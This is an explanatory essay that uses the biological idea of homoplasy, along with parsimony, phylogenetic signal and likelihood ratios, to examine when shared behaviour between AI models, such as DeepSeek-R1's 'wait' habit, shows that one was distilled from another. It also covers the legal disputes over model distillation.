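# Homoplasy in AI Models: Can Shared Behaviour Show Which Model Was Copied from Which?

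## How one AI model can descend from another

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Developers seldom build one from scratch. Many start from the internals of an earlier model, train on text that an earlier model produced, or do both, and they do not always disclose which. Several American companies now accuse foreign rivals of copying their models in this way, often based partly on similarities in behaviour.

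Two AI models that both write "wait" in the middle of a calculation and go back over their working may have developed the habit separately, or one may have learned it from the other. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero, a model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, took up the word during training that rewarded only correct answers in the right format. "Wait" hardly appeared in the early stages and became frequent after step 8,000. DeepSeek then trained six smaller models on worked solutions that contain the same remark, so those models could have copied it. R1-Zero had no such source, according to DeepSeek, and biologists would call its likeness to any other model that writes "wait" homoplasy, a similarity that arose independently.

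### Weights, tokens and training

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how it turns input into output. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Someone reading the finished answer sees only the chosen tokens, not the probabilities, which also show how likely the alternatives were at each point.

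Training sets the weights, normally in stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text, much of it from the web, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to make each actual next token slightly more probable. Fine-tuning continues from those weights on a far smaller set of chosen examples, typically questions paired with the answers the developer wants. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts without an example answer to imitate, a program or another model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek sampled sixteen attempts at each question and scored those in mathematics by whether the final answer matched the known one.

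### How distillation works

Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the common form. A developer sends a set of prompts x₁ to x_N to the teacher T and stores each answer yᵢ = T(xᵢ). The developer then fine-tunes a base student S₀ on the pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) to produce the distilled student S. This requires only the teacher's answers, not its weights or any knowledge of how it was built.

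DeepSeek's six small models show the scale this can reach. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning existing models for two or three passes on 804,745 examples averaging about 5,400 tokens, or some 4.3 billion tokens in total. Around 600,000 of the examples are reasoning problems. For those, DeepSeek sampled several answers to each prompt, kept only the correct ones, and threw out answers that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs. The students therefore learned from an edited version of the teacher's output, with its failures and much of its untidiness removed.

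In distillation from text, a developer trains the student on answers the teacher has written. A developer who can see the teacher's token probabilities can train on those instead. Suppose that at some point in a solution the teacher gives "So" a probability of 0.5, "Wait" 0.3, and all other tokens 0.2 between them. The text records a single draw, say "Wait", and training on it reduces −log q(Wait), where q is the student's probability. Training on the probabilities reduces −Σ p(v) log q(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary, where p(v) is the teacher's probability for v. The expected value of the first quantity over the teacher's draws is exactly the second. Both methods therefore pull the student towards the same target, but text is noisier and needs more examples, and filtering the answers changes the target. Training on probabilities requires the teacher's owner to expose them,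 and the two models must divide text into the same tokens unless the developer builds a conversion. Commercial services mostly return text, with at most a few of the top probabilities, so the current disputes are about distillation from text.

A teacher's output can also enter training as a grade. DeepSeek used its own model DeepSeek-V3 to judge whether some candidate answers were correct before they went into the fine-tuning set. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek had Anthropic's model Claude grade answers against rubrics to provide scores for reinforcement learning. A student trained on scores is not trained on the grader's prose, so it may pick up the grader's preferences without its turns of phrase, and a comparison of writing habits could easily miss the connection.

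### Four relations behind the phrase "copied from"

The simplest relation is weight inheritance, where a developer starts from another model's trained parameters. DeepSeek built DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Weights can pass through several generations of models. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied twelve public models that various groups had made by further training two of DeepSeek's small distilled models. For ten of the twelve, this further training used no additional answers from R1.

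Direct distillation passes on behaviour, even when the teacher and student share no weights. The names of DeepSeek's small models identify both kinds of parent, with "R1" for the teacher and "Qwen" or "Llama" for the source of the weights. OLMo 2, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, was fine-tuned partly on responses from GPT-4o, as Jang and colleagues note. It inherited no weights from GPT-4o, because OpenAI has never released them.

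Two models may also resemble each other because they had the same teacher. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the same 800,000 examples, though their starting weights came from different companies and neither model learned from the other. Another group's model, s1.1-32B, also learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers. Someone who compared it with one of DeepSeek's students without knowing about R1 might well conclude that one had copied the other.

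The reasoning answers in DeepSeek's 800,000 examples came from an intermediate version of R1, saved after a first round of reinforcement learning. Much of the remainder came from data for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek used this collection both to fine-tune the six small models and to finish R1 itself. Strictly, then, the released R1 and its "students" are partly siblings, taught by an earlier R1. DeepSeek and outside researchers describe the small models as distilled from R1, which is accurate enough for most purposes. But even in this case, the best documented in the field, the released R1 is only approximately their teacher.

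Contamination is the least deliberate of the four relations. It occurs when other models' outputs turn up in data that a developer gathered for a different purpose, especially web text. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some of the web pages used to pretrain DeepSeek's base model contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have acquired knowledge from those models indirectly. The researchers say they did not intentionally include synthetic data from OpenAI in the "cooldown", the closing phase of pretraining. Outsiders cannot check this statement, which comes from an interested party and covers only its intentions in one phase of training. The contamination also complicates the explanation of R1-Zero's "wait" habit, because R1-Zero was trained from the same base model, which by the researchers' own account had already been trained on a large amount of written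 reasoning. Reinforcement learning made the habit common, but it is less certain whether reinforcement learning created it.

These relations can combine, and they need not form a tree. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes distilling reasoning ability from one of the R1-series models into DeepSeek-V3. R1's training, in turn, reused fine-tuning data from DeepSeek-V3, and that model also cleaned up R1-Zero's reasoning, so each line contributed to the other's training. If OpenAI's answers on the web did shape DeepSeek's base model, some trace of them could have passed through R1's answers into a small model built on Alibaba's weights, even though the small model's developer never sent OpenAI a prompt.

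### Why theft is a further question

Whether a developer had the right to use what went into a model depends on licences, contracts and law. DeepSeek needed no permission to distil its own models into one another. According to its release note for R1, that model is available under the MIT License, a permissive open-source licence, and customers may use its outputs for fine-tuning and distillation. Jang and colleagues, by contrast, cite terms from Anthropic and OpenAI that bar customers from using outputs to train competing models. Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories of illicit distillation, but it calls the technique "widely used and legitimate" and says that leading developers routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions.

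Two developers could fine-tune the same base model on the same answers with the same settings, where one got the answers with the provider's written consent and the other used false accounts. Their student models would be identical apart from the randomness of training. Nobody could tell from the outputs which developer had consent, because the agreement was never part of the training data.

A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. As introduced in April 2026, the definition covers querying that gets around access controls, relies on fraudulent credentials, or breaks terms that specifically prohibit such training. It doesn't cover training that complies with the owner's terms. The bill also lists circumstances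 from which officials may infer the purpose of the querying, such as its volume and timing, its concentration on particular capabilities, and coordination between accounts. All the listed circumstances concern the querying rather than whether the suspect model behaves like its alleged source.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, and a White House memorandum on foreign distillation followed a day later, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, backs the bill but objects to using terms of service as the test for theft, because they are private contracts that differ between providers, change often, and prohibit plenty of harmless conduct. She would define the offence as deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. Her definition is narrower and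 has the advantage that a company could not create a new category of theft by changing its terms.

The terms used in the debate do not reflect these distinctions. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reports that a sponsor of a separate bill argued that distillation attacks encourage stealing over innovation. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, finds the official position inconsistent because the US government defends training on copyrighted writing as fair use, yet condemns Chinese laboratories for training on the outputs of American models. Her objection concerns which uses of other people's text the law should allow, and settling that question would not show whether a particular model had a particular teacher.

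### What an outside auditor can see

Anyone who can query two models can compare their text. Jang and colleagues assume an auditor with only this access, who has current answers from the suspect and from a set of possible teachers, but no weights, token probabilities, training data or earlier version of the suspect. The text can show which candidate the suspect most resembles, which is relevant evidence about direct distillation. However, a shared teacher, heavy contamination, or weights inherited from a model that someone else had distilled may produce a similar resemblance. If no candidate matches, the same researchers point out, this means only that the present evidence does not favour any of them. The suspect may still have been distilled, because the true teacher may be missing from the set or later training may have removed its traces.

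An auditor can use token probabilities to measure how likely the suspect is to produce another model's answer word for word. Rawat and colleagues use them to look for a shift towards one teacher since an earlier version of the suspect. They describe their approach as needing only black-box access, meaning no view of a model's internals. However, the auditor still needs the suspect's probabilities for text that the suspect did not write, and a service that returns only its own answers does not provide them. The approach also needs a suitable earlier version, which the developer may have withdrawn or never released.

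An auditor who has a model's weights can run the model and so obtain its output probabilities. The auditor can also compare its parameters directly with another model's, which is the most natural test for weight inheritance. This comparison can mislead when a model was trained by distillation. From the weights of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an investigator would trace the model to Meta but learn nothing about DeepSeek, even though the model learned its manner of reasoning from DeepSeek's answers.

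The provider of a commercial model has another kind of evidence, its logs of who sent which requests, when, and from which accounts. These logs are the most direct evidence that a rival collected answers in bulk, but they do not show what the customer did with the answers afterwards. Resellers can also obscure the customer's identity. Anthropic describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated traffic. Logs do not help to identify contamination, because the text reached the web through other people. And where a company has published its model's weights, as DeepSeek did with R1, a developer can run the teacher on its own machines, and the company will have no log of it.

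The word "fingerprint" is used for two of these kinds of evidence. Researchers who study model origins usually mean a pattern in a model's outputs, such as a preference for certain sentence structures, which an outsider can look for in the suspected copy. Anthropic uses "behavioral fingerprinting" to describe systems that identify customers by searching for distillation patterns in its API traffic, the requests that customers' software sends to Claude. When Anthropic attributed three alleged campaigns to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, it cited IP addresses, request metadata, signs from the infrastructure and, in some cases, corroboration from industry partners. It did not base the attribution on similarities between Claude's answers and those of the accused companies' models, so a reader who can only compare the models cannot confirm or refute the evidence.

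## Homoplasy, and why physiological traits can mislead a family tree

Nobody recorded how species arose, and many extinct lineages left no fossils, so biologists infer ancestry largely from resemblances among the organisms they can examine. Only some of those resemblances come from a common ancestor.

### Two causes of likeness

The word "homoplasy" dates from 1870. Zoologists at that time called two organs homologous if they were "the same organ" in different animals, whatever their shape or use. Richard Owen, the anatomist who gave that definition, and others of his school judged sameness against an ideal plan for each group of animals. In *On the use of the term Homology in modern Zoology*, the zoologist Ray Lankester pointed out that followers of Darwin could not consistently mean this. For them, organs in two animals should count as homologous only if both descend from the same organ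 in a common ancestor. He proposed "homogeny" for this relation and "homoplasy" for every other close likeness of form. Biologists adopted "homoplasy", but they mostly use "homology" for what Lankester called homogeny.

Lankester's best example is the heart. Bird and mammal hearts both have four chambers, two of them ventricles, and zoologists of his day matched them chamber by chamber. Lankester thought that the common ancestor probably had three chambers, with a single ventricle. If so, the ventricles as a whole are homologous, but their division into left and right is homoplastic, because it evolved separately in the ancestors of birds and of mammals. He suggested that the needs of a warm body, among other things, favoured the division in both. Whether the two hearts are homologous therefore depends on which feature one compares. Similarly, two AI models might have learned to reason in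 steps from the same training text but picked up the habit of writing "wait" separately.

Lankester also applied the distinction to tools. Two peoples with no contact may each invent similar stone axes, which is homoplasy. If one people's axe then spreads and its makers vary it, the variants are homologous because they all derive from one pattern. They are still only homoplastic with the other people's axes. The axes are a closer analogy to AI models than the heart is, because toolmakers pass on designs by imitation.

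Homoplasy can arise through convergence, parallelism or reversal. In convergence, in the narrow sense, lineages reach a similar result from different starting points, as sharks and dolphins did with their streamlined bodies. In parallelism, they start from similar material and alter it in the same way. For example, many freshwater populations of the three-spined stickleback, a small fish, have independently lost their pelvic spines through deletions in the same stretch of DNA. The boundary between the two is unclear, since all animals share some developmental machinery, and many biologists use "convergence" for both. In a reversal, a lineage loses a feature and returns to an earlier condition. Snakes and several groups of legless lizards descend from animals with legs and lost their own separately.

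Even a truly homologous trait may not show which of several species are most closely related. Birds, crocodiles and frogs have nuclei in their red blood cells, while mice do not. All four descend from an early vertebrate whose red cells had nuclei, and the mouse's lineage later lost them. The nuclei are a shared ancestral trait, so they are not evidence that birds are more closely related to frogs than to mice. The German entomologist Willi Hennig built a method of classification on this point in the mid-twentieth century. Under his method, a shared trait is evidence for a group only if it is derived, meaning that it first appeared in the group's most recent common ancestor. To find out which condition is derived, biologists usually look at an outgroup, a species that they already know branched off earlier. The same rule applies to models with a common base. Two models built on Alibaba's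 Qwen2.5 will share many of its behaviours, and those behaviours are not evidence that either model learned from the other.

### Counting changes on a tree

Derived traits often support different family trees. One way to choose between the trees is parsimony, which means preferring the one that requires the fewest evolutionary changes. For example, among a bird, a crocodile, a mouse and a frog, with the frog as the outgroup, only the bird and the mouse are warm-blooded. Three other traits are found in only the bird and the crocodile, of these four animals: one-way airflow through much of the lung, a muscular gizzard, and a family of proteins that stiffens scales, claws and feathers.

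| Character | Bird | Crocodile | Mouse | Frog | Changes if bird and crocodile are closest | Changes if bird and mouse are closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm blood | yes | no | yes | no | 2 | 1 |
| One-way airflow | yes | yes | no | no | 1 | 2 |
| Gizzard | yes | yes | no | no | 1 | 2 |
| Stiffening proteins | yes | yes | no | no | 1 | 2 |
| Total | | | | | 5 | 7 |

On the tree that joins bird and crocodile, each of the three characters has to appear only once, in an ancestor that the mouse does not share. Warm-bloodedness takes two changes, for a total of five. On the tree that joins bird and mouse, warm-bloodedness appears once, in their supposed common ancestor. Each of the other three characters then takes two changes, because it has to appear twice, or appear once before the crocodile's branch splits off and disappear again in the mouse. Those six changes bring the total to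 seven. A third tree, joining crocodile and mouse, needs eight. The first tree is the most parsimonious because it needs the fewest changes, and it is also the true one.

The consistency index measures how much homoplasy a character shows on a given tree. It is the smallest number of changes the character could need on any tree, divided by the number it needs on that tree. Warm-bloodedness needs at least one change on any tree and two on the true tree, so its index there is 1/2. The other three characters score 1. For all four together, the index is 4/5, or 0.80, on the true tree and 4/7, or about 0.57, on the tree that joins bird and mouse. The index depends on the tree, so nobody can compute it from warm-bloodedness alone. A biologist concludes that a trait is homoplastic because it conflicts with a tree that other evidence supports.

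The count also leaves open which kind of homoplasy took place. Birds and mammals may each have become warm-blooded separately, or the common ancestor of birds, mammals and crocodiles may have been warm-blooded and crocodiles may have lost the trait. Either history takes two changes. Adding lizards and turtles, which are both cold-blooded, helps distinguish the two histories. An early origin would then require four changes, one gain and three separate losses, while two separate origins would still require two.

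Parsimony treats each character as separate evidence, which can mislead when physiological traits evolve together. Warm-bloodedness, for example, comes with a package of traits that includes insulated skin, a fast resting metabolism, and scrolls of bone or cartilage in the nose that save heat and water. Suppose someone scores n traits from this package separately, alongside the three characters that favour the crocodile. The true tree then needs 3 + 2n changes and the false one 6 + n. They tie at n = 3, and at n = 4 the false tree wins by ten changes to eleven, although all four traits are part of being warm-blooded. In *Tetrapod classification* (1982), the palaeontologist Brian Gardiner argued that mammals are the closest living relatives of birds, and many of the features on his list are related to warm-bloodedness. Fossil and DNA evidence has since shown that birds are more closely related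 to crocodiles.

### Why physiology is exposed

Physiological traits are the ways a body works, such as how it gets energy, keeps its temperature, and handles food and waste. Natural selection acts on how well these functions suit the surroundings, so unrelated species in similar surroundings face similar pressures. There may also be few workable solutions, in which case lineages under the same pressure will often arrive at the same one. Darwin warned against classifying species by such adaptive resemblances.

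C4 photosynthesis shows both effects. In most plants, an enzyme called Rubisco attaches carbon dioxide to a sugar. Rubisco sometimes attaches oxygen instead, more often in hot, dry conditions, and the plant uses energy to recycle the product. C4 plants such as maize first capture the carbon in their outer leaf cells with another enzyme, which does not react with oxygen. This produces a four-carbon acid, which gives C4 its name. The acid moves to inner cells and releases its carbon dioxide around Rubisco, at a concentration high enough that Rubisco rarely attaches oxygen. Botanists have counted more than sixty independent origins of this arrangement. It could evolve so often because ordinary plants already make the necessary enzymes for other purposes, so evolution mainly had to change where leaves make them and how much. Amaranth is also a C4 plant, but it would be wrong to group it with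 maize on that basis, because amaranth is a close relative of spinach, which photosynthesises in the ordinary way. Within one branch of the grasses, however, maize, sorghum and sugar cane did inherit C4 photosynthesis from a common ancestor.

Physiological abilities are also easy to lose. Most mammals make their own vitamin C, but humans and guinea pigs cannot, because the gene for the last step broke separately in the two lineages. The loss does little harm to an animal that gets plenty of the vitamin from its food. Because there are many more ways to disable a gene than to build one, a shared inability is usually weaker evidence of common descent than a shared ability.

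Bacteriologists had the most trouble with this, because until the 1970s they had to rely mainly on cell shape, staining and metabolism. Carl Woese's *Bacterial Evolution* (1987) reviews what he and others found by comparing ribosomal RNA instead. This molecule helps build proteins in every cell, whatever the cell feeds on, so a change of diet puts little pressure on its sequence. The new tree split up groups that bacteriologists had defined by metabolism. Purple photosynthetic bacteria were close relatives of many species that do not photosynthesise, including the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Green sulphur bacteria and cyanobacteria, which do photosynthesise, were on separate branches. Woese explained the mixture in the purple group by proposing that its ancestor photosynthesised and many of its descendants lost the ability.

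### Testing the generalisation

Striking cases cannot show that physiology is generally a worse guide to ancestry than anatomy, because writers choose them for being striking. A fair test needs many traits of different types, measured in the same way.

Blomberg, Garland and Ives (2003), in *Testing for Phylogenetic Signal in Comparative Data*, collected 121 traits of animals and plants from published studies, along with the 35 family trees that those studies had used. Phylogenetic signal is the tendency of related species to resemble each other. To measure it they devised a statistic, K, which compares the data with a simple model called Brownian motion. In this model a trait drifts by random steps, and two lineages drift independently once they have split, so species that split recently should be alike. The calculation uses two measures of spread. MSE₀ is the spread of the species' values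 around the estimated value for their common ancestor, and MSE is the spread that remains after allowing for the resemblances the tree predicts. The ratio MSE₀/MSE is large when relatives are alike, but it also depends on the size and shape of the tree. K therefore divides the observed ratio by the expected one:

K = (observed MSE₀/MSE) ÷ (MSE₀/MSE expected under Brownian motion)

A K of 1 means that relatives are as similar as the model predicts, and a lower K means they are less similar than that. Homoplasy lowers K, but so do errors in measuring the trait or in drawing the tree. The researchers left out four ecological traits and averaged the logarithm of K for the other 117. The last column below shows each average converted back into K.

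| Type of trait | Number of traits | Mean log₁₀ K (95% interval) | Equivalent K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body size | 24 | −0.08 (−0.20 to 0.03) | 0.83 |
| Morphology | 35 | −0.15 (−0.23 to −0.07) | 0.71 |
| Life history | 20 | −0.20 (−0.35 to −0.05) | 0.63 |
| Physiology | 21 | −0.27 (−0.39 to −0.14) | 0.54 |
| Behaviour | 17 | −0.45 (−0.63 to −0.27) | 0.35 |

Behaviour showed significantly less signal than every other type. Physiology showed significantly less than body size but did not differ significantly from morphology, which is the comparison the generalisation is mostly about. The result for behaviour is also less firm than it looks in the table. Seven of the studies measured behaviour and another type of trait in the same species, which removes differences between trees. Behaviour had the lower K in five of the seven, but the overall difference was not significant (P = 0.187). Blomberg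 and colleagues suspect that seven studies were too few to detect it. In one of the exceptions, a study of twelve Australian skinks, the lizards' preferred body temperature, which counts as behaviour, followed the family tree clearly (K = 0.45), while the temperature at which they sprint fastest, a physiological trait, did not (K = 0.10).

A trait with a low K can still carry signal. Among the 53 traits whose trees had more than 20 species, 49 followed the tree significantly better than the same values shuffled at random among the species. One of the four that did not was a physiological trait, the maximum metabolic rate of 47 birds, corrected for body mass.

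Alan de Queiroz and Peter Wimberger had reached a different result ten years earlier, in *The usefulness of behavior for phylogeny estimation* (1993). They compared consistency indices, which measure homoplasy directly, and got the same figure, 0.84, for behavioural and morphological characters. The two findings can be reconciled because they concern different kinds of trait. K applies to quantities such as the distance an animal travels in a day, which vary with circumstances and are hard to measure well. The consistency index applies to distinct characters that a researcher has picked out as promising for building a tree, such as a particular courtship display. Some behaviour of that sort is very stable. For social wasps, for example, a tree based on nest building matches the anatomical tree fairly well. The 0.84 figure is therefore good evidence that carefully chosen behaviour can be a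 good marker, but weaker evidence about behaviour in general.

In *Phylogenetic conservatism of functional traits in microorganisms*, Martiny, Treseder and Pusch (2013) tested 89 traits of bacteria and archaea, another group of single-celled organisms, against trees built from ribosomal RNA. Nineteen were abilities, such as fixing nitrogen, that they inferred from the genes in 2,229 genomes. The other 70 were abilities to live on particular carbon compounds, taken from laboratory records of 738 strains. For each trait, they found the branches in which at least 90% of members had it, then measured the average genetic distance from the base of each branch to its members. A large distance means that the trait is old in that branch.

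Of the 89 traits, 83 were distributed non-randomly across the tree, although one of the two tests used a lenient threshold. This is much better than the history of bacterial classification would suggest. But a trait can be distributed non-randomly and still be a poor marker of ancestry. Nitrogen fixation was clearly non-random but appeared in 54 separate clusters. Two nitrogen-fixing bacteria may belong to the same cluster, in which case they probably inherited the ability from a common ancestor, or to different clusters separated by many non-fixing relatives.

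The traits differed mainly in complexity. Oxygenic photosynthesis, which splits water and releases oxygen, needs many genes and occurred in a single deep branch, the cyanobacteria, with an average depth of about 0.10 in ribosomal RNA distance. Sulphate reduction occurred in 20 clusters with a depth of 0.039. The ability to live on a given carbon compound was scattered over shallow clusters with depths below 0.011. Across the traits inferred from genomes, Martiny and colleagues found that those involving more genes occurred in deeper clusters. The one clear exception was aerobic methane oxidation, which needs only three genes but occurred in a few deep branches. The molecular complexity of the food, their alternative measure, explained only about 7% of the variation in how scattered the traits were.

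Later work adds that the same ability can be a good marker in one group and a bad one in another. *Global Distribution of Carbohydrate Utilization Potential in the Prokaryotic Tree of Life* (2022) reports that the use of various carbohydrates followed the family tree in most of the phyla tested, at depths ranging from 3–10% divergence in ribosomal RNA in one phylum to 0.1–0.5% in another. By contrast, *Trait-based approaches for understanding microbial biodiversity and ecosystem functioning* cites studies of bacteria that convert nitrate to gas, in which important functional traits matched ribosomal RNA relatedness poorly.

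Physiological traits are therefore poor markers of ancestry only when they are simple abilities that lineages readily gain, lose or exchange, or broad descriptions of complicated ones. The broad category "photosynthetic" misled bacteriologists, but the specific water-splitting apparatus of cyanobacteria would have been a good marker. The evidence that physiology as a whole is a worse guide than anatomy is weak, and the evidence against using behaviour depends on which kind of behaviour is measured.

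### Genes that converge and genes that move

Homoplasy also occurs in DNA, which has only four letters. Suppose two lineages start with the same letter at a position and it changes in both. The chance that they end up with the same new letter is one in three, even when all changes are equally likely. These coincidences are scattered at random and tend to cancel out over a long sequence. Selection is more likely to mislead, because it can push many positions in the same direction.

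Prestin is a protein in the inner ear that helps mammals hear high frequencies. Dolphins and many bats navigate by the echoes of high-pitched sounds, an ability they evolved separately. In *Convergent sequence evolution between echolocating bats and dolphins*, Liu, Cotton and colleagues (2010) built a tree from prestin sequences. It grouped dolphins with echolocating bats, although dolphins are more closely related to cattle and hippopotamuses. The researchers found evidence that natural selection had driven the matching changes. A biologist who had only this gene would have drawn the wrong tree, for much the same reason that earlier biologists drew wrong trees from physical traits.

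With prestin the remedy is to look at other genes, but convergence can affect many genes together. In *Evidence for an ancient adaptive episode of convergent molecular evolution*, Castoe, de Koning and colleagues (2009) reported more than a hundred parallel changes between snakes and agamid lizards in the proteins encoded by the DNA of mitochondria, the parts of the cell that release energy from food. The changes were spread over all 13 of these proteins, and the team concluded that adaptation had probably driven much of the convergence. Genes in the cell nucleus place agamids with chameleons and iguanas rather than with snakes. The team later reported that a few of the parallel changes were enough to produce a wrong tree, even in a data set with thousands of positions. They warn that standard tree-building methods are vulnerable to this. More mitochondrial data would not have helped, because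 the 13 proteins work together and respond to the same demands on the animal's energy supply.

In bacteria, genes also move between lineages. Viruses carry DNA from one cell to another, bacteria pass each other small rings of DNA called plasmids, and some cells take up loose DNA from their surroundings. Biologists call this horizontal gene transfer, and it is one way antibiotic resistance spreads between species. According to *Microbial functional diversity*, simple traits are the most likely to transfer because a virus or plasmid can carry the few genes they need. This may partly explain why the simple traits in Martiny and colleagues' study were so scattered.

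A transferred gene does not fit neatly into Lankester's scheme. The copies in donor and recipient are homologous, as one descends from the other, but the two bacteria neither inherited the trait from their common ancestor nor evolved it independently. Biologists detect such transfers by comparing a tree of the gene with a tree of the rest of the genome. If the gene's nearest match is in a distant species while the other genes match close relatives, transfer is the likely explanation. Direct distillation between AI models is more like gene transfer than ordinary descent, since a student can get its behaviour from one model and its weights from another.

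The best markers of common descent are changes that are very unlikely to happen twice and that do not benefit the organism. Insertions of mobile DNA, which occasionally copies itself to new places in the genome, nearly meet both conditions. A copy can land in any of a huge number of places, and most copies have no useful effect, so similar surroundings do not favour the same insertion in unrelated animals. Reversals are rare because cells seldom remove a copy cleanly. The direction of change is also known, because the ancestral state is the one without the copy. If two species carry the same element at exactly the same place, it probably landed there once, in a common ancestor.

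*Phylogenetic relationships among cetartiodactyls based on insertions of short and long interspersed elements* (Masato Nikaido, Alejandro Rooney and Norihiro Okada, 1999) used these insertions to show that the hippopotamus is the closest living relative of whales. Anatomists had usually placed hippopotamuses with pigs, and whales are so adapted to the sea that their bodies are a poor guide to their ancestry. Insertions can mislead too, because some sites attract them and an element occasionally inserts itself twice at the same site. And if an ancestral population splits twice in quick succession while only some of its members carry an insertion, two species that are not each other's closest relatives can inherit it by chance. Researchers therefore look for several insertions, at different places in the genome, that support the same grouping.

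## When a shared trait is evidence of common origin

Biologists trust an insertion of mobile DNA because two lineages would hardly ever acquire the same one separately. Charles Darwin applied similar reasoning to whole organs in *On the Origin of Species* (1859). His general rule was that the less a part of an organism has to do with "special habits", the more it matters for classification, and he called adaptive traits "almost valueless to the systematist". He quoted Richard Owen on the dugong, a sea mammal. Owen looked to an animal's reproductive organs for clear signs of its relatives because they have the least to do with how it lives and feeds.

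The philosopher Elliott Sober compares two shared traits in *Common Ancestry and Natural Selection in Darwin's Origin* (2010), an essay for the National Humanities Center. Humans and monkeys both have tailbones, which are useless to humans and would be hard to explain if humans did not descend from animals with tails. Sharks and dolphins both have torpedo-shaped bodies, but natural selection would probably produce that shape in any large marine predator, whatever its ancestry. How strongly a shared trait supports common ancestry therefore depends on whether selection favoured it in both lineages.

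### The likelihood ratio

Sober and the mathematician Mike Steel (2015), in *Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry*, put this into numbers. An observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first, and the likelihood ratio measures by how much:

likelihood ratio = P(both have the trait | common origin) ÷ P(both have the trait | separate origins)

In a dispute over distillation, the auditor already knows that the supposed teacher has the habit. The likelihood ratio is therefore the share of that teacher's students that have the habit, divided by the share of unrelated models that have it.

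Turning the likelihood ratio into a probability requires a prior, an estimate made before looking at the habit. Suppose the prior probability that a model was distilled from a given teacher is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. If 90% of the teacher's students and 40% of unrelated models have the habit, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.4 = 2.25. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives new odds of 2.25 to 19, or a probability of about 11%. The table compares this habit with a rare one. All the figures are invented.

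| Observation in the suspect model | Share of students | Share of unrelated models | Likelihood ratio | Probability of distillation, from a 5% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common habit present | 90% | 40% | 2.25 | 11% |
| Common habit absent | 10% | 60% | 0.17 | 0.9% |
| Rare habit present | 50% | 0.1% | 500 | 96% |
| Rare habit absent | 50% | 99.9% | 0.50 | 2.6% |

Although half of the student models lack the rare habit, finding it is much stronger evidence of copying than finding the common one. The common habit is more useful for ruling out copying, because its absence cuts the odds of copying to a sixth of what they were. An auditor who reports only matches omits this evidence.

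People who disagree about the prior can still agree on the ratio. A company with logs of suspicious queries might reasonably start from 50%, and the common habit would then raise its estimate to 69%, though most of that figure would come from the logs.

### When similarity favours common ancestry

Sober and Steel show that a shared trait favours common ancestry whenever five conditions hold:

- A species is as likely to have the trait under one hypothesis as under the other.
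- Once the state of the ancestors is fixed, the two species evolve independently.
- None of the probabilities is exactly 0 or 1.
- If there were two separate ancestors, the state of one gives no information about the other.
- An ancestor with the trait makes the trait more likely in both descendants, or less likely in both.

The algebra is short. Let c be the chance that an ancestor has the trait. Let a be the chance that the first species has it if its ancestor did, and d the chance if its ancestor did not. Let b and e be the same two chances for the second species. Then

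P(both | common) − P(both | separate) = c(1 − c)(a − d)(b − e)

This is positive when (a − d) and (b − e) have the same sign, as the last condition requires. Standard models of how a two-state trait evolves all meet the conditions.

Traits with three or more states can break the last condition. Sober and Steel imagine an ancestor with a 49% chance of being in state 1, a 49% chance of being in state 3, and a 2% chance of being in state 2. Selection drives the first species to state 2 only from state 1, and the second only from state 3. If both species are now in state 2 and share an ancestor, that ancestor was almost certainly in state 2 already, so the probability of this match is about 2%. With separate ancestors, the probability is about 51% squared, or 26%, which makes the match about thirteen times more probable if the species are unrelated.

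A shared habit could likewise be evidence against distillation in AI models, because a developer who distils a rival may remove the rival's best-known habits from the training answers. If only 10% of students kept a habit that 40% of unrelated models have, the likelihood ratio would be 0.25, and finding the habit would lower the probability of distillation from 5% to about 1.3%. Similarity is evidence of common origin only under certain conditions. *Modus Darwin Reconsidered* argues that inferring common ancestry from similarity has serious limitations, and that Darwin did not reason that way.

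How much a similarity counts for depends mainly on p, the probability that a species has the trait at all. If two species split very recently, the ratio is about 1/p. It then declines with time. In the simplest model that Sober and Steel use, where t is the time since the split and r the rate of change,

likelihood ratio = 1 + ((1 − p)/p) × e^(−2rt)

For a trait with p = 0.001, the ratio starts at 1,000 and falls to about 500 when the exponential term reaches one half. For p = 0.4, it starts at 2.5 and falls to 1.75. Further training has a roughly similar effect on a student model because it gradually replaces what the student learned from its teacher.

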